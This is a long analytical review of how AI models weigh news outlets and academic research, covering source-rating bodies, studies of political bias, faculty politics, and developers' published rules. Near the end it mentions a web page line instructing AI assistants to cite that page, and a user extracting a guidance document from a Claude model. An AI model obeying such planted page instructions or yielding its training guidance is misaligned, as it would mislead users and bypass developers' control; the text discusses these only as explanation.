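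NewsGuard's journalists score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria. *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024) lists the points for each: 22 for not repeatedly publishing false content, 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly, and 12.5 each for correcting errors and for separating news from opinion. Five smaller criteria, such as avoiding deceptive headlines, make up the other 35. Researchers often treat sites that score below 60 as untrustworthy.

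The test on false content is worth 22 of the 100 points, so an outlet that fails only that test still scores 78. The score therefore mainly measures editorial practice, which should be related to accuracy but isn't the same thing. It also describes the whole site, and *Friends as Sensors* (2026) warns against reading it as the accuracy of any single article.

Media Bias/Fact Check covers more than 9,200 sources and rates their factual reporting and political bias separately. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) gives the formula for the site's bias score, which runs from −10 on the far left to +10 on the far right. Positions on economic policy and social values count for 35% each, and balance in news reporting and bias in editorials for 15% each, so the score mostly measures an outlet's political positions rather than how slanted its coverage is.

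The site also publishes an overall credibility rating. According to *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), this rating combines an outlet's factual accuracy, bias, traffic and age. A firmly partisan outlet can therefore score lower than a neutral one even if it makes no more errors. Using the rating as evidence that partisan outlets are inaccurate is partly circular.

The lists agree well with one another. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) describes how six expert lists were compared, found to be very similar, and merged into one score by extracting the pattern they share. Yang and Menczer used this merged score as their expert rating. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (2022) compared NewsGuard with a list compiled from academic and fact-checking sources. On 1,677 sites that appeared in both,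 agreement on which were untrustworthy was 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

This rules out one company's whim as the explanation for the ratings, but the raters could still share a slant, and extracting the common pattern from six lists would preserve it. Goldman's argument about agreement among experts applies here too, since six lists add little to one if their compilers read the same fact-checks and have similar politics.

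Right-leaning outlets score lower on average. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) reports a correlation of −0.35 between the merged quality score and how far an outlet's audience leans right. Lean therefore accounts for only about 12% of the variation in quality scores, and many right-leaning outlets score well while many left-leaning ones score badly.

The size of the gap also depends on which outlets are in the sample, because a set of right-leaning outlets can be mostly well-rated newspapers or mostly badly rated websites. *The Role of Search Engines* (2025) counted results for searches on LGBTIQ+ subjects by political lean and NewsGuard score. The highest of five score ranges held 58% of Bing's right-leaning results, compared with 17% of those from Mojeek, a small independent search engine.

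Conservative critics think the ratings are slanted. The Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, has repeatedly compared NewsGuard's scores with AllSides' labels of political lean, and it blames right-leaning outlets' lower average scores on NewsGuard's bias. In June 2024 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, opened an investigation into NewsGuard's government contracts and its effect on protected speech. That November Brendan Carr, who later became chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to large technology companies about their dealings with NewsGuard, which he called part of a "censorship cartel". NewsGuard replies that it applies the same apolitical criteria to every site.

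Much of this dispute is about power over advertising and speech, which has no bearing on whether the scores are accurate. A lower average for right-leaning outlets doesn't settle that question either, because it could result from biased raters or from less reliable outlets. The critics' case is stronger where the criteria require judgement, since raters have to decide which stories to check and what counts as presenting information responsibly. If they look hardest for the kinds of falsehood that circulate on the right, they will find more falsehoods there, even if every individual finding is correct.

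### Accuracy or politics

The strongest support for the accuracy explanation comes from a comparison with voters. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) had three open models rate 27 American outlets and compared their ratings with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of factual reporting and with a survey of how much voters trust each outlet.

| Correlation with | Three models | Media Bias/Fact Check |
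|---|---|---|
| Media Bias/Fact Check | 0.80 to 0.84 | – |
| Democrats' trust | 0.36 to 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Independents' trust | −0.05 to 0.14 | 0.77 |
| Republicans' trust | −0.24 to −0.01 | −0.47 |

The models were much closer to the experts than to any group of voters. Wenzel Neves and colleagues argue that what looks like a left-wing bias in models may only be agreement with experts, whose ratings happen to be closer to Democrats' opinions than to Republicans'. If the experts were merely expressing Democratic opinion, Independents would probably agree with them less than Democrats do, but they agreed slightly more.

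The models may have learned the experts' ratings directly, which weakens this evidence because a model that repeats a rating adds no new information. One of them, GPT-OSS 120B, named Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides in nearly 2% of its explanations. Learning the ratings directly may also help explain why the correlations are so much higher than the 0.50 that Yang and Menczer found, though well-known outlets are probably also easier to rate.

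The figures also can't all describe one set of model ratings. If a model correlates with the experts at 0.84 and the experts correlate with Independents at 0.77, the model must correlate with Independents at about 0.3 or more, but the highest figure in the table is 0.14. The researchers matched each prompt to the scale of the ratings they would compare it with, so the models answered one question about factual reporting and another about trustworthiness. The models apparently answered the two quite differently, so their distance from voters may partly reflect the wording.

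Some evidence also supports the political explanation. Agreement with experts can't account for the bias that Yang and Menczer measured, because they had already subtracted the experts' scores. If seven of nine models rate left-leaning sites more favourably than the experts do, something else is contributing, unless the models are only exaggerating differences in the experts' ratings. Exaggeration is a real possibility, because Wenzel Neves and colleagues found that their models' ratings were more spread out than the experts'.

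Training text is one possible source of the extra bias. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) matched documents in three public training collections to a list of partisan news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the matched documents. But the list contains 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones, so the left would supply 79% even if every outlet contributed equally. The imbalance per outlet is therefore modest, and partisan outlets of both kinds made up less than 2% of each collection. What Wikipedia, academics and other journalists write about Fox News may well affect its rank more than the number of its own articles in the training text.

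The experiments on choosing and citing articles can't distinguish between the explanations. Khan et al. and Dai et al. used AllSides' labels for political lean but did not match the outlets on reliability. If the right-leaning names in their samples belong to less reliable outlets on average, a model that selected only for accuracy would also have favoured the left-leaning names.

### A test that could separate the explanations

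The clearest test would compare how models rank outlets that are equally accurate but lean in opposite political directions. If models rank them equally, the accuracy explanation is right. If models still rank the right-leaning outlets lower, they have a political slant.

Loru and colleagues showed three models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B, the homepages of 2,302 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. The models flagged 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. The researchers then compared the models' mistakes on equal samples of sites from the left, centre and right. Among sites that NewsGuard considers reliable, all three models called right-leaning ones unreliable substantially more often than the others.

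The words the models picked out as decisive fit a political explanation. For unreliable sites, these words included "Trump", "Biden", "deep state" and, for one model, "conservative". Right-leaning terms were common in descriptions of unreliable sites, while neutral or left-leaning terms were common in descriptions of reliable ones.

However, NewsGuard's "reliable" label covers every score from 60 to 100, so the left- and right-leaning sites with that label may not have been equally reliable. Suppose a model's judgement equals NewsGuard's score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The model would wrongly rate an outlet with a score of 65 as unreliable about 31% of the time, and one with a score of 90 about 0.1% of the time. If reliable right-leaning sites cluster just above 60 and left-leaning ones near 90, the models would make the mistakes that Loru and colleagues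 found even if they had no political slant. Comparing left- and right-leaning sites with the same scores would show how much of the difference remains.

Exact matching can also mislead, because ratings contain errors. Suppose right-leaning outlets truly average 60 and left-leaning ones 80, and 30% of the variation in ratings within each group is error. A right-leaning outlet rated 75 is probably overrated, with an average true quality of 70.5. A left-leaning outlet with the same rating is probably underrated, with an average true quality of 76.5. A model that scored outlets by their true quality would put the left-leaning one 6 points higher on average, and would look biased because the two ratings are equal.

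A better study would therefore measure accuracy without relying on the rating bodies. Fact-checkers with differing politics could check a random sample of each outlet's factual claims with the outlet's name removed. Random sampling would answer the complaint that raters look for errors mainly on one side, and hiding the names would prevent an outlet's reputation from influencing the verdict. This is expensive, and none of these studies did it. We would learn more from even a few dozen carefully matched pairs than from another comparison of thousands of sites using the existing scores.

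Researchers could run an easier test with invented outlets, much as Schuster and colleagues did with agencies and newspapers. Each label would state an outlet's political lean and its accuracy record, for example that an audit found errors in 2% or 10% of its articles. The article would stay the same. A model without a political slant should respond to the error rate and treat conservative and progressive outlets with the same record alike.

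The same idea works with real names, as it did when Song and colleagues added missing prices to product listings. Adding the same audited error rate to articles from CNN and Fox News would show how much of a model's preference between them comes from assumed differences in accuracy. Any preference that remained would be much harder to defend on grounds of accuracy.

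## Political leanings in academia and their effect on research

A model that defers to academics will repeat their mistakes, which does the most harm when the mistakes are all in the same direction. Surveys and voter rolls show that American academics lean left, but the evidence that this slants their findings is much weaker.

### Counting professors' politics

*How Politically Diverse Are University Faculty?* (Shaw and Siddiqi, 2026) reviews 24 American studies published between 2012 and 2025. Shaw and Siddiqi wrote it for Heterodox Academy, a membership organisation that campaigns for a wider range of viewpoints in universities. Nearly all the studies found more left-leaning than right-leaning academics, but the ratios ranged from 2:1 to 82:1. The most rigorous and comprehensive studies tended to find the smallest imbalance. A larger imbalance would have helped Heterodox Academy's campaign,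 so this conclusion deserves some extra weight.

These are some of the results in the review:

| Faculty studied | Method | Left or Democratic | Right or Republican | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year colleges nationwide, 2016–17 | Survey | 60% | 12% | 5 to 1 |
| 55 leading universities, 2024 | Survey | 62% | 13% | 5 to 1 |
| One state's public universities, 2024 | Voter registration | 38% | 12% | 3 to 1 |
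| Yale, 2025 | Registration and donations | 66% | 2% | 37 to 1 |
| Harvard arts and sciences, 2022 | Survey | over 80% | 1% | 82 to 1 |
| Harvard arts and sciences, 2025 | Survey | 63% | 10% | 6 to 1 |

The national survey is probably the best benchmark. It had more than 20,000 respondents, and the Higher Education Research Institute weighted their answers to represent full-time faculty who teach undergraduates. Of these faculty, 28% called themselves middle of the road. About 25% of Americans call themselves liberal.

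The Harvard figures show why ratios mislead when one group is tiny. If 2% of the 2022 respondents had been conservative instead of 1%, the ratio would have halved to about 41 to 1. Ratios also leave out moderates.

Faculty surveys may undercount conservatives, because conservatives may be less likely to respond. Only 5.6% of the faculty invited to the 2024 survey of 55 universities responded. In a well-regarded 2007 study, follow-up interviews showed that nonrespondents were slightly more conservative than respondents.

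The one survey that found more conservatives than liberals probably overcounts conservatives. Florida's legislature required it in 2022, and 25.1% of the teaching staff who answered called themselves conservative, compared with 15.7% who called themselves liberal. The faculty union had told its members to ignore the survey. By contrast, Owens and Woodworth (2026) report in *Are Florida's Universities Echo Chambers?* that university employees' political donations go heavily to Democratic committees, while 51% of Florida residents' donations go to Republican ones.

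Chin, Ortega and colleagues (2025), in *Politics of the professoriate*, matched the entire faculty of one state's public universities, about 17,000 people a year, to voter records, which don't depend on anyone answering a questionnaire. In 2024, 45% of registered faculty were Democrats and about 41% belonged to no party. Since 2014 the Democratic share had fallen by 6.8 percentage points and the Republican share by 4, mainly because the people joining the faculty differed from those leaving. Unaffiliated professors who voted in a primary tended to choose the Democratic one, so the unaffiliated aren't all neutral.

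A larger study, *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?* (Baum, Endara and Paulson, 2026), found a similar balance by matching salary records from the flagship universities of 33 states to voter records. At the average university, 41% of the faculty were Democrats, 12% were Republicans, 18% had no party and 29% were not registered. Some of the unregistered are foreign citizens, whose politics can't be determined from voter records.

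### What donations add

Political donations can distinguish a moderate Democrat from a socialist, at least roughly, while party registration can't. The political scientist David Primo used a scoring method that places donors and politicians on one scale according to who gives to whom. Someone who gives to Susan Collins, a moderate Republican senator, gets a different score from someone who gives only to the more conservative Ted Cruz. The scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and negative scores indicate liberal leanings.

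Primo's data covered more than 112,000 faculty members at 55 leading universities, according to UnHerd. The Washington Examiner's *College faculty are 'only slightly less left-leaning' than Bernie Sanders* (2026) reports that the average faculty donor scored −1.02, close to Senator Bernie Sanders's −1.14. Almost no faculty donors were conservative, whereas donors in general included a clear group of conservatives.

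Only a little over a quarter of the faculty had a score, and donors are not a random sample. Baum and colleagues found that 40% of Democratic faculty donate, compared with 27% of Republican faculty. At a university where 41% of the faculty are Democrats and 12% are Republicans, those rates would produce a ratio of about 5 to 1 among donors, compared with 3.4 to 1 among all faculty. In Reason's *New Study Finds Average College Professor 'Only Slightly Less Left'*, John K. Wilson calls Primo's study worthless because both the donors and the universities are unrepresentative. The article counters by citing a study that identified about 80% of Yale's faculty and also found hardly any Republicans. The Yale result supports Primo's findings about elite universities but not about the few thousand other colleges. Primo argues that surveys and voter rolls have representativeness problems just as serious.

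The score also measures whom people fund, which can differ from what they think about policy. A professor with mixed views who gives only to strongly liberal candidates, perhaps to oppose a particular president, would get a strongly liberal score. Professors' views vary by issue. In *Ideology in the Classroom*, Wright, Hecht and Saxe (2025) surveyed more than 2,200 faculty at research universities. Respondents overwhelmingly agreed that climate change is a crisis and that Donald Trump threatens democracy, but a substantial minority took conservative positions on gender identity, immigration and diversity programmes.

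### Differences between fields and countries

Fields differ much more than these averages suggest. In a study of voter registration at top-ranked universities that Shaw and Siddiqi describe, the number of Democrats for each Republican was:

| Field | Democrats per Republican |
|---|---|
| Anthropology | 42.2 |
| Sociology | 27.0 |
| English | 26.8 |
| Biology | 9.4 |
| Mathematics | 5.5 |
| Chemistry | 4.5 |
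| Economics | 3.0 |

In the state that Chin and colleagues studied, the Democratic share of registered faculty ranged from 29% in computer science to 58% in social work. No large group of departments was more than one-fifth Republican.

These figures all come from the United States, where two parties and public voter rolls make counting easy. The European evidence is less direct. Baum and colleagues cite European studies in which extra schooling made people more liberal on social issues. If that is right, European academics should also lean liberal on those issues, since they have had the most schooling, but this is not evidence of their views on taxes or trade. A European professor who supports public health insurance might also count as conservative at home but left-wing on an American scale.

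### Why academics lean left

One explanation for academia's liberal lean is that liberals are more likely to want academic careers. Baum and colleagues saw similar sorting at one flagship university, where students who arrived as liberals took more courses from Democratic instructors, and the gap widened once students could choose electives. The instructors' politics didn't seem to change the students' own. Taking about three more courses with Democrats lowered a student's chance of being a Democrat by a statistically insignificant 0.4 percentage points, and the researchers could rule out an increase of more than 0.46 points. Family background may also matter. Shaw and Siddiqi cite a study in which academics were 12 to 25 times as likely as other Americans to have a parent with a PhD.

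Another explanation is discrimination. Heterodox Academy describes surveys in which philosophers, social psychologists and academics at California's state universities said they would be willing to discriminate against ideological opponents. These stated preferences could overstate or understate how much committees discriminate when they judge real applications. Conservatives may also avoid a profession they expect to be hostile, which would look like self-selection in the data.

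A professor quoted by Fox News explains the donations more simply, saying that academics support the party that supports universities. Republican attacks on universities may well have pushed some academics towards the Democrats, but those attacks can't explain the whole lean, because researchers had already documented one in the mid-twentieth century.

Discrimination would be worse for research than self-selection, since it would remove people for disagreeing. But either could leave a field without the members most likely to challenge a popular conclusion, and by Goldman's argument, agreement among those who remain would then be weaker evidence for that conclusion.

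### One dataset and 71 teams

In the most direct test of whether politics changes results, 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to estimate whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Before starting, they stated whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Their 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the results and found that pro-immigration teams tended to report more positive effects on support for welfare than anti-immigration teams.

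The unadjusted average estimates were close, at +0.014 for the 31 pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for the nine anti-immigration teams. After adjusting for the researchers' disciplines, experience and team size, Borjas and Breznau put the gap at 0.085, which is equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates.

Nobody had to falsify anything to produce the gap. Combinations of five design choices accounted for about two-thirds of it:

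- whether to combine attitudes to different programmes into one index
- whether to count all immigrants in a country or only recent arrivals
- whether to use a statistical model that treats countries and years as separate levels
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the survey's 2016 round

Other participants graded each team's design without seeing its results. The moderate teams scored highest and the pro-immigration teams lowest. Borjas and Breznau caution that the graders may have preferred conventional designs, which aren't always the most accurate.

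The finding is now seriously disputed. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduce the numbers but argue that they depend on how the original study coded disciplines. Four teams were each the only one in their category. A statistical model with a separate adjustment for each category can fit a lone team perfectly, so that team provides no information about ideology. Those four teams' 80 estimates contradicted the hypothesis, and including them made the effect statistically insignificant.

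In *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl report no significant effect in 81 of 84 versions of the analysis. They also object that the effect appears only after adjusting for discipline, and that Borjas and Breznau never explain why discipline should have hidden it. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions. Their original paper reports a significant effect in 88.2% of 883 versions, at a looser significance threshold.

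Each side chose which versions to count as reasonable, the same freedom the experiment set out to study. With only nine anti-immigration teams, small choices matter a lot. It is also unclear which answer favours immigration, since some libertarians, as a reader of *No evidence of ideological bias* points out, like immigration *because* they think it weakens support for welfare. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that competent teams can reach very different answers from the same data, but only weakly supports the claim that ideology changes results.

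Even if Borjas and Breznau are right, the effect on a field's average could be small. In their adjusted figures, pro-immigration teams' estimates were 0.027 above those of moderate teams, and anti-immigration teams' estimates were 0.057 below. With 31 teams in favour, 31 moderate and nine against, the average of all 71 would be about 0.005 above the moderate teams' average. Without the nine anti-immigration teams, it would be about 0.014 above, nearly three times as far. The distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the estimates was about 0.12. A language model that relied on a single study would face far more error from design choices than one that used the average.

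### From finding to publication

Reviewers can introduce a slant even if researchers don't. Borjas and Breznau describe a classic experiment in which psychologists each reviewed one of two manuscripts about students who had occupied a campus building. The manuscripts were identical except that one reported that the activists had better well-being and the other worse. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when the activists were doing better. In a more recent Norwegian experiment, researchers rated the same research design higher in quality when its conclusion supported left-liberal views.

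These experiments work like label-swap tests, but they change the conclusion instead of the source. A surprising result is a fair reason to look harder for mistakes, so some difference in ratings could be defensible. But if most reviewers find the same conclusions surprising, the published record will tilt against those conclusions. Suppose reviewers accept 50% of sound studies with a left-friendly conclusion and 40% of equally sound ones with a right-friendly conclusion. If equal numbers of each are submitted, about 56% of the published studies will have a left-friendly conclusion.

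Journals also filter out studies for reasons unrelated to politics. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) examined about 100,000 articles from more than 150 political science journals. Fewer than 2% of the statistical papers reported only null findings in their abstracts, and more than 90% highlighted significant results.

A shared political expectation does more damage when null results go unpublished. Suppose 1,000 teams study an effect that doesn't exist. At the usual 5% threshold, about 25 will find a significant effect in one direction and 25 in the other, and the 950 null results will mostly go unpublished. If researchers distrust the results they didn't expect and shelve half of them, readers will see about 25 studies supporting the expected effect and 12 or 13 supporting the opposite. A model that counts published papers will then report a two-to-one majority for the expected effect.

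Primo thinks something like this happened in finance. Papers questioning the returns from environmental and social investing were almost absent from the top journals until a political backlash began in 2021, and then they started to appear. Primo concedes that the cause is hard to prove, and better data or greater interest in the subject could also explain the timing.

### Which questions researchers ask

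A field's research can be politically slanted even if none of it is false. In *The ideological orientation of academic social science research 1960–2024* (2026), James Manzi used language models to rate the politics of about 600,000 abstracts. Roughly 90% of the politically relevant ones leaned left, and every discipline's average was left of centre in every year.

Dolan (2026), in *New research finds a persistent and growing leftward tilt*, describes how the model scored each abstract from 0 (far right) to 10 (far left) on the American political spectrum of 2025. It classed 180,311 abstracts, about 30% of the total, as politically relevant. As a check, Manzi had it score articles from known political organisations and papers in theoretical mathematics. It placed the articles on the correct sides and classed the mathematics papers as irrelevant to politics.

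The 90% figure is best read as a measure of subjects and framing, since a left-leaning rating doesn't mean that a paper is wrong. A study that finds racial discrimination in hiring would probably be rated left-leaning whether or not its methods were sound. Dolan also notes that researchers may write abstracts in fashionable language that doesn't reflect their data, and that the model's own biases could affect where it places the political centre.

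Accurate research can still mislead if most of it studies only one side of an issue. Suppose extra police patrols reduce burglaries but also increase wrongful stops, and 90% of the papers examine the stops. A model that summarised those papers faithfully would give a lopsided account of whether patrols are worthwhile.

Other measures place some fields differently. ProMarket's *Is Social Science Research Politically Biased?* (2023) describes a method that scores research by whether left-leaning or right-leaning think tanks cite it. Economics and political science came out left-leaning, while finance and accounting came out right-leaning, and the result persisted after controlling for topic. Think tanks cite research that supports their positions, so this method too measures a paper's political usefulness more than its accuracy. *Political Language in Economics* (Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu, 2024)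 showed that a program could predict economists' political behaviour from the text of their articles, so their politics and their writing are at least related.

Academics can also leave out opposing views when they choose what students read. In *Do Campus Monocultures Create Groupthink?*, Hess describes a search of 27 million syllabi for prominent left-leaning works on subjects such as racial bias in criminal justice. About nine in ten courses that assigned these works assigned no competing view. Hess also cites a review of every article that *American Quarterly*, the leading journal of American studies, published from 2022 to 2024. The review classed 80% of the articles as critical of the United States and none as positive.

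Judging whether politics has damaged a whole discipline is harder. The chancellors of Vanderbilt University and Washington University in St. Louis asked ten scholars to assess the humanities and related social sciences. In *State of Scholarship Report* (2026), Rosen, Rubin, Wilentz and seven colleagues found serious work in every discipline. According to a summary by Heterodox Academy, they also concluded that political criteria had displaced scholarly ones, modestly in philosophy and severely in anthropology. Scholars at the University of Virginia dispute the report's methods and conclusions (The Cavalier Daily, *U.Va. Humanities scholars push back on national report alleging politicized scholarship*, 2026).

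Kelkar (2026), in *What does it mean for social science scholarship to be "ideological"?*, describes a misattribution in a book on internet platforms that has more than 7,600 citations on Google Scholar. In discussing AltSchool, a chain of schools funded by technology investors, the book credits a *New Yorker* journalist with the conclusion that data had turned teachers into "data-enabled" detectives. The journalist was quoting the school's founder, and her article stressed the gap between the founder's ambitions and the classroom. The error made the technology seem more powerful than her reporting did, which suited the book's argument. A model that relied on the citation count would have no reason to check the attribution, though it could correct the error by reading the original article.

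Kelkar, who is sympathetic to the chancellors' report, still thinks such cases are hard to judge. Scholars accused of overstating their evidence for ideological reasons can reply that the accusation reflects the critic's own ideology. This happens most on subjects close to everyday politics.

### Whether politically slanted findings fail more often

If politics made researchers careless with findings they liked, those findings should fail more often when other teams repeat the studies. In *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?*, Diego Reinero, Jay Van Bavel and colleagues tested this on 194 psychology papers that other teams had tried to replicate, with more than 1.3 million participants in total. Doctoral students and members of the public from across the political spectrum read each abstract and judged whether the finding favoured liberals or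 conservatives.

Liberal findings were as likely to replicate as conservative ones, whatever the politics of the person judging them. A finding's slant was also unrelated to how often other researchers cited it. There was modest evidence that findings strongly slanted in either direction replicated less well, but the strength of the original statistics predicted replication much more consistently.

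Reinero and Van Bavel explain in Scientific American's *Researchers' Politics Don't Undermine Their Scientific Results* that the team included people who expected different results and that it chose its analysis in advance. This makes it harder to dismiss the study as psychologists defending their own field. Reinero and Van Bavel also credit peer review with preventing groupthink, but the reviewer experiments give some reason to doubt that.

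Replication can expose flukes and fabrication but not a biased measure, because the repeat study uses the same measure. Primo cites an example from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, in which a study treated disagreement with environmentalist beliefs as a "denial" of reality, although some of the beliefs were vague or disputed. Another team could repeat that study exactly and get the same misleading result. Replication also can't reveal studies that nobody ran. If few of the 194 findings favoured conservatives, as seems likely in psychology, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

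The evidence for a political slant in research is strongest for the choice of subjects and framing, moderate for peer review, and weak for results. Jussim (2023), a leading critic of academia's left skew, argues that if an extreme skew is enough to delegitimise academia, then academia has delegitimised itself. The size of the skew alone can't support that conclusion, since chemistry also leans left.

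### How much ten agreeing studies are worth

A reader usually can't tell which way a field's errors run, or whether they run in any direction. The reader can still allow for the possibility that the studies share errors. Suppose *n* studies estimate the same quantity with equally large errors, and any two studies' errors have a correlation of ρ. Their average is as precise as the average of this many independent studies:

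effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten studies with a correlation of 0.3, this is 10/3.7, or about 2.7. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging ten studies with independent errors divides the variance by ten, because the errors partly cancel. A shared error doesn't cancel, because every study contains it. A correlation of 0.3 means that shared causes produce 30% of the variance in each study's error.

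Adding more studies helps surprisingly little:

| Correlation between errors | 10 studies count as | 100 studies count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Shao and colleagues calculated a figure of 1.70 for three reports at the same correlation. This is a little lower than the 1.88 this formula gives because their calculation is for yes-or-no reports that all agree, whereas the formula is for averages of numerical estimates.

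Suppose ten studies find that a policy raises an employment index by an average of 8 points, and each study has a standard error of 10 points. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard error of about 3.2, which puts it 2.5 standard errors above zero and makes it fairly convincing. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, the standard error is about 6.1 and the average is only 1.3 standard errors above zero, which chance could easily produce.

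The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, because none of these studies measured the correlation for any field. Politics is also one possible cause of correlated errors among others. Researchers who use the same survey, learn the same methods and submit to the same journals will share errors even if they vote differently. The researchers in the immigration experiment all used the same data, so averaging their 1,253 estimates could not have removed a flaw in the survey itself.

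### Chemistry and contested social questions

A field's political lean is a poor guide to how much to discount its research. Chemistry has 4.5 registered Democrats for each registered Republican and economics only 3, yet politics is a more plausible source of error in economics. Both parties have positions on the minimum wage, so an economist may want a particular answer before seeing the data. A chemist measuring the boiling point of ethanol has no such political reason to prefer one result.

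Chemists also have less room to reach a preferred answer. A wrong claim about a reaction fails when another laboratory or a factory tries it, whatever the politics of the people there. Social scientists often can't run a decisive experiment and must choose among many defensible ways to analyse their data. The 71 teams' results show how much those choices can change the answer. The correlation in the formula is therefore likely to be higher where researchers care about the answer, have many defensible methods and can rarely run a decisive test.

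Any discount for political bias should depend on the question as well as the field. Sociologists who count how many people live alone have little political reason to get it wrong, while medical researchers may have one when they study a disputed treatment. When the question is whether large doses of a vitamin prevent colds, the trials' size and funding matter more than the researchers' politics.

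If a field does slant left, a paper from it that supports a conservative claim deserves more weight than one that supports a progressive claim, because it goes against the field's leanings, just as a business lobby's concession goes against the lobby's interests. Anyone who applies this rule should also apply it to research about academia. Professors probably welcome the finding that they don't change their students' politics, so readers should examine it as carefully as they would examine a finding they disliked.

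### Discounting academia doesn't vouch for its rivals

If a source deserves less trust, a reader should move back towards the view they would have held without it. Suppose ten independent studies each make a claim 1.5 times as likely. Together they raise its probability from 50% to about 98%. If shared errors make the ten studies equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones, the probability rises to about 75% instead, so the claim is still more likely to be true than false.

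Lowering confidence in a claim below 50% takes evidence against it, and the disagreement of a think tank or podcast host that always disagrees with universities provides none. Both may also depend on academic work, since think tanks pick the papers that support their positions. A reader who switched from journals to such a source would be replacing a literature that has some shared errors with a selection of papers made by someone with a known preference.

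An alternative source deserves weight, as academia does, if it has some chance of reporting the opposite and a record of being right. A central bank's forecasts, a company's audited figures and a conservative economist's reanalysis of public data can all meet that standard. They are most useful when their errors have different causes from academics' errors. In the employment example, one new study with the same standard error but entirely independent errors would add more information than 90 more studies from the same field.

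## What developers and governments tell models about sources

Training leaves a model with tendencies in how it treats sources, and developers use written rules to reinforce or correct them. Some publish long statements of principle that guide training. Most also write a system prompt, instructions that the software places before every conversation. These rules matter most when official bodies, academic researchers and the public disagree, because the developer must then either choose which of them the answer should follow or leave that choice to the model.

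### Objectivity in OpenAI's Model Spec

In the 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told them to take an objective point of view by default. On factual questions, they should use reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions such as euthanasia, they should present laws, social norms and cultural views without taking a side, but they should clearly condemn slavery and genocide.

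When a topic has several significant views, the model should give the strongest arguments for each and divide its attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". These two measures can conflict, and the section doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. If 60% of the public but only 10% of the relevant researchers believe a claim, the model could give it most of the answer or a single sentence. The section also doesn't define a reliable source. Its emphasis on scientific support suggests that research should outweigh agency announcements and popular opinion, but the model has to infer this.

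OpenAI also warns against false balance. If there is no valid opposing view, the model should answer directly. It may explain that a theory has no evidence, but it shouldn't try to persuade the user. Another rule forbids the model to pursue its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or omission. A model that cited only left-leaning newspapers might break this rule even if every sentence was accurate. But a preference the model picked up by accident in training may not count as an agenda.

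The Spec also ranks levels of "authority", which determine whose instructions a model follows, not which sources it believes. OpenAI's firmest rules rank highest, followed by instructions from developers who build on its models, then instructions from users. Web pages and search results have no authority by default. A model can still believe what a health agency's page reports about vitamins, but it should normally ignore a line on that page telling AI assistants to cite the page above all others.

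Developers and users can override a model's objectivity, but only with an explicit instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model's factual stance shouldn't drift without one. For example, a developer may tell the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and people who use the developer's app may not know about the instruction. OpenAI promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own system messages in ChatGPT.

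OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. The company retired most of the style rules but kept objectivity as one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one. This limit matters more now that the Spec also covers how models should use memories of past conversations. In Yang and Menczer's experiment, one sentence assigning a political identity changed how models ranked news sites.

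In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. An earlier update on 18 August clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. These changes limit what can shift a model's point of view, but they don't appear to settle which source it should rely on when an agency's position conflicts with the research.

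OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow its Model Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) report that the company's later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s on its own test suite. The suite tries to cover the whole Model Spec with few examples, so the overall score is weak evidence about how the models treat sources.

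### Calibration in Claude's constitution

Anthropic relies less on rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) mainly describe the values and character they want Claude to have. Anthropic uses the document in training, and the web version describes it as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude.

Askell and colleagues want Claude to hold convenient conclusions to at least the same standard as inconvenient ones, and to be willing to disagree with experts. In late 2025, a user extracted an earlier version of their guidance from Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic confirmed that the extracted text was based on a real training document. That version explicitly called for Claude's confidence to follow evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicted with the position of a scientific or government body.

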